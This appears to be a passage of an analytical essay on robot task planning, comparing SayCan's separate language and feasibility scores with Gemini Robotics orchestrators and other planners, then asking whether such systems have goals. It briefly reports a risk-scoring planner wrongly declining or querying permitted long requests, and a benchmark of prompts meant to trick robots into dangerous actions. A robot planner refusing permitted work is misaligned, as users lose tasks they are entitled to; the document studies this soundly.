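| Why a subtask failed | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
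|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model didn't complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans, so the choice of orchestrator affects the plan. The action model's failures also fell, although both columns used the same action model. This could be chance, or the better orchestrator may have written instructions that were easier to carry out. In SayCan's published error figures, a better language model similarly appeared to reduce affordance errors.

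The table has no row for feasibility, so if the orchestrator asks for a jacket on a rail that the arm can't reach, a reviewer could classify the failure as either a wrong instruction or a failed action. For a similar failure in SayCan, Ahn and colleagues could at least check whether the affordance score had been high.

The action model alone, with written reasoning switched on, made at most 44% progress on these tasks, while the pair often made nearly 80%. The team attributes the gap to the action model's smaller size and its training, which focused on movement. Progress includes partial credit, so neither figure is comparable with SayCan's success rates.

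π0.5, a 2025 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses one network for both planning and control. It first writes a subtask, such as picking up a plate, then produces the movements for it. The subtask shows what the model is about to attempt, but it has no separate feasibility score.

### Feasibility as a judgement to be tested

Google DeepMind (2026) upgraded the orchestrator in April 2026 and released a successor, ER 2, in July. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare action models or navigation software as tools, which ER 2 then calls. In their demonstration, ER 2 directs Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot to fetch popcorn.

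The team now tests how well the orchestrator judges feasibility instead of computing feasibility separately. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the orchestrator can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. The benchmark can show how often the orchestrator is right, but not why it made a particular choice.

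ER 2 has also learned to judge how complete a task is. Given a video frame, the model assigns the task to one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It picks the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It is better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. SayCan used PaLM's score for "done" and a constant of 0.1 for the same purpose. ER 2's judgements aren't chances of success, though, because a robot could be 80% of the way through tying a bin bag and still be about to tear it.

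The closest published figures to a chance of success are averages for whole tasks. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the July action model, running on the Apollo 2 humanoid, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts and screwed one in in 36%. If the two were independent, the robot would manage to change a bulb about a third of the time. A planner that multiplied language scores by success rates could take out the old bulb and ask a person to fit the new one. Neither Parada nor Hansen and Xu describe the orchestrator as receiving such rates, so it would have to learn about the robot's difficulty with screwing bulbs in from training, from its instructions or by watching an attempt fail. An average would also be a crude substitute for an affordance score, which depends on the robot's current position.

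One feature still reflects Gibson's idea that feasibility depends on the agent. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, several robots can recognise each other's physical strengths and divide up a job accordingly. SayCan had one robot, so its scores didn't need to account for differences between robots, such as which of them could easily reach an apple.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next action model in November. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports that the action model ran on Apollo 2 robots in two Mercedes-Benz plants, where an embodied reasoning model tracked the workflow. The robots sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate. The cars on the line determined which part had to come next, so this result is good evidence of reliable movement but little evidence about planning. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for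 robots*, Parada stressed that developers must choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks.

The new model also has a mechanism that steers the robot away from physical hazards while it is working. IT之家 reports that this increased safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people. There is no indication that the mechanism changes which step the orchestrator picks. Developers can compare the robot with and without it, which they can't do for an ability spread through the whole network.

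Open-ended instructions also remove a protection that Ichter and Hausman saw in SayCan's closed list, so the orchestrator now has to refuse dangerous requests itself. UA.News reports that, on 1,500 prompts meant to trick a robot into dangerous actions, the safety rate was 98.8% with Gemini 4 Argon doing the reasoning and 73.5% with ER 2. IT之家 gives 99.5% and 82%. The newer model did much better in both accounts, though they evidently don't report the same measure.

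Some researchers make refusal an explicit output. In *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026), a model controls a simulated gripper seen from above and outputs either a movement or one of three labels declaring the task infeasible. The model should output "UNDEFINED" when the request mentions an object that isn't there, a label SayCan didn't have. The label shows which kind of obstacle the model identified, but not how close the model came to attempting the task anyway.

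*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of whether robot planners decline requests they shouldn't attempt, describes the robot's abilities in the prompt, including that it can navigate locally and reposition itself "when feasible". A second model classifies the reply as an attempt to do the task or a decision not to. The designers supply what the robot can do in general, and the model has to infer what it can do in the current scene. Changing a sentence in the prompt could therefore change the plan even if the robot stayed the same.

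### Learned values during training and at the moment of choice

Value functions have returned in training. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, released in November 2025, learns from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections that people make while it works. A separate value function estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. The training program uses it to judge whether a stretch of movement went better than expected:

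$$\text{advantage} = -N + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *N* is the number of steps taken, and *V* is minus the expected number of steps remaining. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is predicted to need 40 more steps, and ten steps later the prediction is 25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, because those ten steps made the progress expected to take 15. The program labels movements with a high enough advantage as good, and the action model learns to produce movements that match the label. When the robot is working, the model receives the "good" label as part of its input.

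Physical Intelligence reports that this training more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks include folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The value function's output for each frame of a recording could show where an attempt went wrong. But the value function is used only before the robot starts, and its effect is mixed into the action model. The user also chooses the task, such as making an espresso, and the value function scores how well the robot does it.

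A method that Nakamoto and colleagues published in 2024 uses values during the task instead. An existing action model suggests several movements, and a separately trained Q-function scores each one so that the robot can favour the highest. As in SayCan, every option has a score when the robot chooses. But this Q-function also takes the instruction as input, so a low score for reaching towards a can might mean that the grasp would fail or that the user wanted a different can. The score therefore combines feasibility with relevance to the instruction, which SayCan scored separately.

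### Planners that keep a separate check

In *LLM-GROP*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) handle language and feasibility separately in a robot that sets a dinner table. A language model first generates spatial relations between the objects, such as a fork to the left of the plate. The program turns these relations into positions on the table, and a motion planner checks which positions are feasible.

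The team also trained a vision system to choose where the robot should stand, using overhead images paired with heatmaps. Each point on a heatmap gives the robot's success rate when it drives to that spot and handles the object from there. Unlike SayCan's distance rule, the heatmap can lower the score of a spot close to a chair, even though the chair isn't on the robot's stored map.

The planner weighs these success rates against the time and effort involved. For example, it could choose a nearby spot with a 90% chance of success over one with a 95% chance that requires a long drive around the table.

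The robot completed 84.4% of its real-world trials, though people rated its work below that of experienced waiters. The language model decides where objects go, such as putting the fork on the left, while the heatmap and the travel required determine where the robot stands. One weakness is that the heatmap doesn't account for a thin fork being harder to pick up than a mug, because the team assumes the robot handles any object within reach without error.

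A more recent planner uses separate scores to decide whether to act at all. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, have a language model compare each request with a map of a simulated home. It gives three scores between 0 and 1. The ambiguity score *s_a* is high for "go to the chair" when there are several chairs, and the hallucination score *s_h* is high for "go to the piano" when there is no piano. The conflict score *s_c* is high for a refrigerator in the bedroom when the only refrigerator is elsewhere. The program combines them:

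$$R = 0.30\,s_a + 0.40\,s_h + 0.30\,s_c$$

Before it uses *R*, the program rejects the request if *s_h* exceeds 0.80 or *s_c* exceeds 0.85, and asks for clarification if *s_a* exceeds 0.40. Otherwise, it goes ahead when *R* is at most 0.30, asks for clarification when *R* is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and rejects the request when *R* is higher. The program checks the scores separately because a weighted sum can hide one serious problem. For example, if a request involves a piano that doesn't exist, with *s_h* at 0.9 and no other problems, *R* is only 0.36. Without the separate limits, the robot would ask about the piano instead of rejecting the request.

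With these constants, the last rule can never apply. The largest *R* that passes all three limits is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695, just under 0.70. Every rejection at this stage therefore comes from a single score crossing its own limit. Anyone can work this out from the written rule, which would be impossible if a network made the same decision internally.

Sobczak and colleagues compared this system with two planners that used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, but no separate risk scores. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

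| Correct result | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | Map tools and risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about an ambiguous request (41) | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Rejects a request for a missing object (40) | 27 | 37 | 33 |
| Rejects a contradictory request (30) | 26 | 26 | 29 |
| Plans a one-step request (34) | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| Plans a request with several steps (61) | 49 | 40 | 26 |

The risk scores helped with ambiguous and contradictory requests, but the system planned far fewer of the long ones correctly. Caution, the explanation Sobczak and colleagues give, seems to account for only part of this. In their results, the system wrongly declined or queried 17 of the 61 long requests, compared with 13 for the planner with map tools. Of the requests it accepted, it planned 18 incorrectly, compared with eight for the other planner. So most of the difference between the two planners came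 from incorrect plans for accepted requests.

All three scores are explicit, but they don't measure what SayCan's affordance score measured. If boxes block the corridor to the sofa, "go to the sofa" can still get a low risk score, because the sofa is on the map. A language model produces the scores from a summary of the home rather than from a robot's attempts. An engineer can trace a refusal to *s_h* = 0.9 and the limit of 0.80, but explaining why the model gave 0.9 is as hard as explaining any of its other outputs.

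### One request in two systems

Suppose a user says "bring me a snack" to a robot at a kitchen counter. An apple is within easy reach, and a bag of chips is slumped in a corner. The SayCan entries below use invented scores, and the Gemini Robotics 1.5 entries follow the system's published design.

| Stage | SayCan | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the options | PaLM scores every listed skill, with 0.30 for picking up the chips and 0.20 for the apple | The orchestrator reads the request together with the camera images |
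| Judging feasibility | The affordance scores are 0.1 for the chips and 0.9 for the apple | The same network takes reach into account, if anything does |
| Choosing | The products are 0.03 and 0.18, so the apple wins | The orchestrator writes "pick up the apple" |
| After a missed grasp | The text lists the apple as picked up | The orchestrator or the action model may notice and try again |
| Stopping | "Done" wins after its discount | The orchestrator judges that the task is complete |

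Both robots bring an apple. In SayCan, the language model scored the chips higher than the apple, but the affordance scores reversed the order. If the chips had been as easy to grasp as the apple, the robot would have chosen them, which anyone can confirm by recalculating the combined scores.

For Gemini Robotics 1.5, the available record is the written instruction and any reasoning that came before it. That reasoning may or may not include an explanation for the choice, such as that the apple is closer or that fruit is a healthy snack. To test whether reach mattered, an experimenter could put the chips in the middle of the counter and repeat the request several times. If the robot then usually brought the chips, their position had made a difference, but if it still brought the apple, the preference probably had another cause.

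The newer system is generally a better choice than SayCan if the user only wants a snack. It is much more likely to deliver the apple after a missed grasp, and it can ask what kind of snack the user would like and handle requests that no listed skill covers.

### What multiplying rules out

The difference between the two designs can be stated exactly. At a given point in a SayCan plan, write *L_a(i)* for the language score of skill *a* under instruction *i*, and *A_a(s)* for its affordance score in state *s*. When all the scores are above zero, the comparison between skills *a* and *b* is

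$$\log\frac{L_a(i)\,A_a(s)}{L_b(i)\,A_b(s)} = \log\frac{L_a(i)}{L_b(i)} + \log\frac{A_a(s)}{A_b(s)}$$

The robot ranks *a* higher when the sum is positive. The first term depends on the request and the second on the room. A change in the room therefore shifts the comparison by the same amount for every request, which makes SayCan's two influences easy to separate.

It is also a limit on what SayCan can do. Suppose the robot is holding either an apple or a sponge, the user has asked for one of them, and the robot must choose between bringing the object over and putting it down. It should bring the object only if it matches the request. Let *x* be the first term in the equation for bringing over putting down, and *y* the second. Correct behaviour requires

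$$x_{\text{apple}} + y_{\text{apple}} > 0, \qquad x_{\text{sponge}} + y_{\text{sponge}} > 0$$

$$x_{\text{apple}} + y_{\text{sponge}} < 0, \qquad x_{\text{sponge}} + y_{\text{apple}} < 0$$

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the sum of all four terms must be positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum must be negative. No scores can satisfy all four conditions, however good the language model and the value function are. SayCan's text doesn't help, because it lists the object the robot was supposed to pick up, not the one it is holding.

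A network that reads the request and the image together can compare the held object with the requested one. It can do this because the room's effect on its output depends on the request, which also makes the two influences hard to separate afterwards. Even a carefully engineered network of this kind therefore loses some traceability. A designer could recover some of that traceability by adding a third printed score for whether the held object matches the request, but would need to anticipate each such comparison.

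When a system pairs an orchestrator with an action model, the instruction passes between them as text, so an experimenter can still intervene by replacing "pick up the apple" with "pick up the chips". If the robot picks up the chips without trouble, the arm's limits didn't force the choice of the apple, although the orchestrator may have wrongly estimated what the arm could do. Experimenters can edit the action model's written reasoning in the same way. In Google DeepMind's tests, robots made more progress on long tasks with this reasoning switched on, so the text evidently affects the movements, but that doesn't establish that each sentence gives the real reason for the movement after it.

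Researchers can also look inside a network for activity that tracks whether an object is within reach, alter that activity, and see whether the chosen step changes. This could show more than the written reasoning does. The alteration is necessary because a network may represent reach without using it to choose a step.

The separation also makes the system's choices easier to explain. To predict SayCan's first step for ten requests in ten arrangements of the kitchen, someone needs ten sets of language scores and ten sets of affordance scores, and multiplying them gives all 100 answers. With a merged network, moving the chips may have a different effect for every request, so an experimenter has to test all 100 combinations, several times each if the model's output varies.

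## Whether the behaviour shows goals, and whose

SayCan's scores let us trace why the robot fetched an apple and left the chips, but whether anything in the system wanted the user to have an apple is a separate question. The statement "the language model chose something healthy" could express any of three claims, and people often take evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

### Knowledge, preference and an end

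The most modest claim is that the language model supplies knowledge of how tasks are usually done. PaLM gives a high probability to picking something up after finding it, and to using a sponge after a spill. If that is all it supplies, another model trained on similar text should produce much the same steps. Its scores should also be close together when several objects would work equally well, so the robot's choice should depend on which is nearer or easier to grip.

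A stronger claim is that the model supplies preferences when the request doesn't settle which option to choose. "Preference" here means only a consistent tendency to favour some acceptable options over others. If PaLM prefers the apple to the chips, it should score the apple higher however the user words the request for a snack, and a different model might score the chips higher.

The strongest claim is that the model pursues a goal of its own. This claim also predicts that the model will favour the same outcome when a request doesn't call for it, even if that serves the user's request less well, and that it will favour another route to that outcome when the first is blocked. If PaLM's goal were to improve people's diets, a request for a soda should raise the score for water, and removing the apple from the skill list should raise the score for some other healthy food, even if the user wanted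 chips.

All three claims predict that the robot will usually bring a suitable snack when asked for one, so a successful errand isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

### Water and an apple

In the best-known case, a user who has just exercised asks for "a drink and a snack to recover". The kitchen held eight drinks and six snacks, so 48 pairs would have literally met the request. The robot brought water and an apple. Ahn and colleagues explain that the algorithm must understand recovery to mean something healthy, and so avoid soda and chips.

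There is a good case for crediting the language model. No other component contains information connecting exercise with water. The affordance scores don't depend on what the user says, and the skill list treats water and cola alike. In Google Research's online demonstration, a user who says "I'm tired" and asks for a snack that gives energy gets an energy bar, and the apple's combined score is 0.00. In the workout example, the apple scores 0.19 at the first step and the energy bar 0.00. The robot, the skills and the scoring rule are presumably the same in both runs, so the change in wording must have affected the scores through PaLM.

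The word "healthy" comes from the researchers. In the demonstration, the sentence PaLM generates before the scoring names a water bottle and an apple, but it doesn't mention the exercise or the recovery, or give a reason for either item. The researchers' explanation may well be correct, but it isn't in PaLM's output.

The prompt weakens the case further. SayCan's standard examples never mention an apple, but the printed prompt for the variant that writes a sentence before its plan does. In that prompt, a request for "some snacks" leads to a nine-step plan to bring jalapeno chips and an apple. Replacing the chips with water gives exactly the demonstration's plan, so the demonstration probably used this prompt or a similar one. When a user asks for three things at once, PaLM writes "I will do one and then the other", which is odd for three tasks but matches the prompt's two-task example.

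So PaLM may have done less here than it seems. It had to find a drink, and it chose the apple over the chips, the two snacks in the example. That could reflect a preference for healthy food after exercise, but it is one choice between two items. The photographs in the first version of the paper also show water and an apple, presumably with FLAN as the language model and the standard prompt, whose snack example has a Twix and dried fruit. They are better evidence in one respect, because FLAN couldn't have copied the apple, though the water bottle appears in two of the standard examples.

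The skill list may partly explain the choice of the apple, because the robot can only choose from the skills on it. Someone who has just exercised might prefer a towel or an open window, but no score could have led the robot to provide either. The apple was also the only fruit in the kitchen, and the other snacks were four kinds of chips and an energy bar, so even a weak association between recovery and healthy food would lead to the apple nearly every time. In a kitchen with bananas, yoghurt and nuts, the same association might make the robot look indecisive. Still, the skill list would have allowed cola and chips, so it can't explain the choice alone.

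The case for attributing the goals to the designers is that a different exponent, cutoff or example can change the snack while PaLM and the value function stay the same. How much this matters varies from step to step. At the first step of the workout errand, the combined score for "find a water" was apparently more than five times that for "find an apple", while their distance-based affordance scores could differ by at most a few percent. Water would have ranked first with almost any positive exponent on the language score. The designers instead influenced this errand earlier, through the prompt and the decision to have PaLM write a sentence before scoring.

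The goals can perhaps most simply be attributed to the user, who asks for a drink and a snack and states a purpose. Google Research shows four requests that all begin "I spilled my orange soda". The first asks for a replacement, the second for something to clean it up with, the third for the soda to go in the trash, and the fourth for all three. The first three requests lead to a new soda, a sponge and a trip to the trash can. In each case the aim comes from the end of the user's sentence.

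The user didn't mention water, however. That part plausibly comes from the many people who have written about exercise and drinking water. Their writing trained both PaLM and FLAN, which would explain why the two models produced the same pair. This explains less when writers disagree, as they do about the right response to "bring me a snack". The planner still has to choose a response, and which writers' habits prevail depends on the training data and the model.

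### When goal talk predicts well

A more general philosophical test for goals is Dennett's intentional stance, on which it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps predict what the system will do. *Talking About Large Language Models* applies this stance to robots like SayCan's.

Assuming that a SayCan robot has a goal helps predict its behaviour as long as nothing goes wrong. An observer who assumes the robot is trying to deliver water will correctly predict that it drives to the user after picking up the bottle. If the robot misses the grasp, the same observer will expect it to try again, as a person who wanted the water would, but someone who knows the algorithm will correctly predict that it will drive to the user with an empty gripper.

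Shanahan distinguishes the bare language model, which only assigns probabilities to text, from the larger system that contains it. He accepts that a bare model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but thinks it is misleading to talk about the beliefs of something entirely passive. It at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs. He allows an argument that SayCan's skill descriptions have a real connection to the things they name, because they link the robot's perception to its actions. He still recommends as much caution with SayCan as with a chatbot, because its language model learned from text alone and the robot uses language only to receive requests and name its steps. If anything, he credits the model with too much, since he describes it as producing the skill descriptions, when people wrote them and the model only scored them.

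In his later clarification, Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy from the bare model, through chatbots and models that take images, up to robots, with the need for caution gradually lessening towards the top. He cares whether a system changes what it does after finding something out, as a person does after walking over to check whether a pot is full of water. SayCan doesn't fit neatly into this hierarchy, because the system as a whole can respond to a missing sponge while PaLM receives only text. The later planners that take camera images directly come closer to his pot example.

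### Whose preferences a language model represents

A preference can also influence a text without belonging to the model that produced it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model can infer what a text's author probably believes, wants and intends, and then continue the text accordingly.

Andreas illustrates this with a small language model trained on 10,000 short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. One kind of author believed one set of statements, a second kind believed a different set, and a third kind believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Nothing in a document identified its author. A simple classifier could still identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth item in a document. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first kind of author, that kind of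 author believed 89% of the statements the model wrote.

Andreas concludes that the model could imitate each kind of author but wasn't an agent with any of their beliefs, since its training documents contradicted one another. He reports a similar result for a larger model trained on 82 million product reviews. One unit in that model tracked whether a review was favourable, and holding the unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of what the model wrote.

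SayCan's prompt also contains a character, a kitchen robot that grants every request in the examples. PaLM scores each skill by how likely it is to be the next thing this helper would write. On Andreas's account, the bias towards water belongs to the helper that PaLM infers from the text, roughly as a line in a play belongs to the character.

The designers could test this account by rewriting the opening so that the robot worked for a soda company and liked to promote its products. If "find a coke can" then scored higher than "find a water" after a workout, the earlier preference depended on the character. If water still scored highest for a dozen characters, it would be fairer to attribute the preference to PaLM itself. Andreas's evidence makes the first result plausible, but Ahn and colleagues tested only one character, the helpful kitchen robot.

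### If the actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold.

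The same test works on SayCan. Suppose someone reprogrammed "bring it to you" so that the robot drove to the trash can. PaLM would still give the step a high score after "pick up the apple", because the text would be the same, and the robot would take every apple to the trash. SayCan does respond when somebody moves the apple out of reach, because its existing scores already cover changes in the situation, but it has no way to respond to a change in what its skills accomplish.

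Kenton and colleagues also ask whether the process that created a system would have adapted. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, SayCan's engineers would notice the apples in the trash and correct the skill. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and this seems right for SayCan.

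SayCan closely resembles an arrangement in which an "actor" takes whichever action a "critic" rates highest, and the critic learns to make its ratings match the real reward. In detail, that arrangement can be described as two agents with different objectives, but at a coarser level it can be described as one agent pursuing the reward. SayCan has two sets of ratings. The learned pick values come from training on whether a grasp succeeded, and PaLM's probabilities come from training on text. Neither was trained on whether users got what they asked for. The people who wrote the examples and judged the plans did consider that, so SayCan can be described as one agent that tries to satisfy users only if those people are counted as part of the agent.

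A language model might do better on this test than a thermostat, because a prompt can describe the change to it. Kenton and colleagues require only that the system be made aware that its actions have new effects. If a line in the prompt explained that "bring it to you" now ends at the trash can, a capable model might lower that step's score. This would be evidence that its scores depend on a step's outcome as well as on how familiar the sentence is. It would not yet be evidence that the model has a goal of its own, because the step would still be good or bad only in relation to the user's request.

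### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They choose a possible goal, work out what a system pursuing it would do at different levels of competence, and measure how much better this predicts the actual behaviour than guessing at random does. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, with *U* as the value of the outcome, the predicted behaviour is

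$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

and the measure, for a choice among *k* options, is

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log\frac{1}{k}$$

The constant β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and at large β it nearly always takes the best option.

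Suppose users ask for an apple or a sponge equally often, both are within easy reach, and the robot always brings one of the two. The table shows how well three invented patterns of behaviour meet each of two possible goals.

| What the robot does | Goal: the object matches the request | Goal: the user gets an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Always brings what the user requested | 0.69 | 0 |
| Brings what the user requested eight times in ten | 0.19 | 0 |
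| Always brings the apple | 0 | 0.69 |

The maximum for two options is log 2, or 0.69. An obedient robot shows no sign of a goal involving apples, even though it delivers many of them. Its behaviour appears goal-directed only when the goal includes the request. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that takes instructions. The last row shows how a fixed goal would appear to an outside observer. But a robot that could grip only apples would get the same 0.69, because the calculation uses the robot's behaviour and doesn't separate the contributions of its parts.

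Applying the measure to PaLM alone wouldn't help. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a deterministic system always gets the highest value when the goal may be any function of its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it outputs isn't very informative.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area on a grid, and the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four. As the goal became easier, reaching it gave less evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked strongly directed at those squares. A robot given an open request, such as "a snack", could mislead an observer in the same way. If it always brings the nearest snack, and that is usually an apple, it will seem to have a goal of fetching apples.

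A weak robot can also look aimless when it is only incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

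In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is 2/3. The researchers estimated each ability by testing it separately, then simulated how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task.

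Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The newest of these models are well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but the method still applies.

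This measure assesses how a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone else has given it, so a high value wouldn't show that the model has goals of its own. There is also little to measure in PaLM's part of SayCan, because the program decides how many times to consult PaLM and what to ask. PaLM can't take an extra look or skip one. A modern planner that chooses when to check the camera could fail to check when it should.

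*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) objects that consistent failure may still reflect a lack of ability, so behaviour alone can mislead. It supplements behavioural tests with probes, which check whether information about the goal can be read from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. The agent it studied coped well with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it. In a kitchen, a user might introduce such a cue by saying, "I've just peeled an apple for my son. Bring me a snack." If the apple's score rose, what looked like a preference might only be an effect of the repeated word "apple".

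### Swapping one part at a time

None of these accounts establishes which part of SayCan a preference comes from. A swap experiment could test this by changing one part, holding the rest fixed and recording which object the robot tries to fetch. The requests would have to leave the choice open, such as "bring me a snack" or "bring me something to drink". Requests that name an object would serve as a control, since a swap should rarely change the result.

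The researchers should place each snack in each position equally often, or the robot will seem to prefer the nearest one. They should also try several names for each object, because "multigrain chips" may score lower than "apple" because of the wording alone.

| What changes | What would count as evidence of its influence | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The new model consistently favours a different snack | The tilt is common to both models' training text, or comes from another part |
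| Skill list | With new foods on the list, the robot picks one of them over the apple | The apple was a real favourite among many options |
| Scoring rule | A new exponent or cutoff changes the snack | One option was far ahead in both scores |
| Prompt examples | The robot switches to whatever the new snack example contains | The model's own associations outweigh the example |

Swapping one part at a time isn't quite enough, because the effect of one part can depend on another. The snack example might influence PaLM's choice but not a later model's. Two versions of each of the four parts make 16 combinations, so 20 open requests would need 320 first choices. That is manageable, since most of the work is rescoring text and the robot doesn't have to complete the errands.

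If PaLM favours the apple under every prompt and rule, and another model favours the chips just as steadily, that would be good evidence that the preference belongs to the language model. If both models favour whatever item the example contains, the designers supplied the preference. If both favour the apple whatever the example contains, the preference most likely comes from the human writing they have in common. I think a mixed result is most likely, with different requests fitting different descriptions.

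Even the clearest of these results would not show a goal. To show one, experimenters would need to test requests that conflict with the supposed goal, such as a plain order for a soda, and to change what the actions achieve. They could state in the prompt that the bag marked "chips" now contains sliced fruit. A model whose scores depended on the user's health should then favour the bag after a workout, while one that only associates the word "apple" with exercise should not. If a model passed this test and its scores also leaned towards the fruit when the user had asked for cola, across many wordings and with several routes blocked, the third claim would deserve to be taken seriously.

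### Several models in one robot

Researchers have already run the same robot with different language models, but to find out which works best. Ahn and colleagues' exchange of FLAN for PaLM is the closest to the swap described here. About nine of the 15 requests that describe an object indirectly leave the choice of object open, including "bring me a soda" and "bring me a snack". But the published comparison gives only success rates, which can't show whether the two models tended to choose different objects.

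Later comparisons have the same limitation. Google DeepMind reduced planning errors by replacing one orchestrator with another, and Andon Labs' Butter-Bench compares how well different language models complete household errands with the same robot vacuum. Such results are evidence about the first claim, since a model that plans better presumably has more usable knowledge of how tasks go, but they give little information about preferences. The *ICLWorld* results are slightly more informative about preferences because they show a difference in how models behave when they fail. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra admitted defeat in a larger share of their failed runs than agents built on a DeepSeek model, though this may reflect how well the models detect failure as much as any inclination to be candid.

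### What SayCan's design rules out

Some versions of the third claim can't be true of SayCan, whatever the swaps would show. PaLM only scores or writes text, so it never acts, and it receives no image of the kitchen. It also gets no report of whether the user drank the water, so it couldn't adjust its scores to bring about a result in the kitchen that hadn't happened yet.

PaLM also can't carry a private intention from one step to the next. Each time the program scores the skills, PaLM's only input is the prompt, the request and the steps chosen so far, all of which anyone can read. An experimenter could replace PaLM with FLAN after the fourth step of the workout errand, and FLAN would receive the same input PaLM would have received. If the robot still went back for the apple, the second half of the errand wouldn't have depended on anything particular to PaLM.

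This doesn't rule out a standing bias. The same network computes the scores at every step, so if training had biased it towards apples, that bias would recur each time without any memory. The scores for the current step could also take later steps into account, as people's written plans do. The variant with a written sentence leaves slightly more room for such influences, since PaLM composes some of the text that its later scores depend on. In the workout errand, that text promised a water bottle and an apple, and it stayed in PaLM's input for all nine steps.
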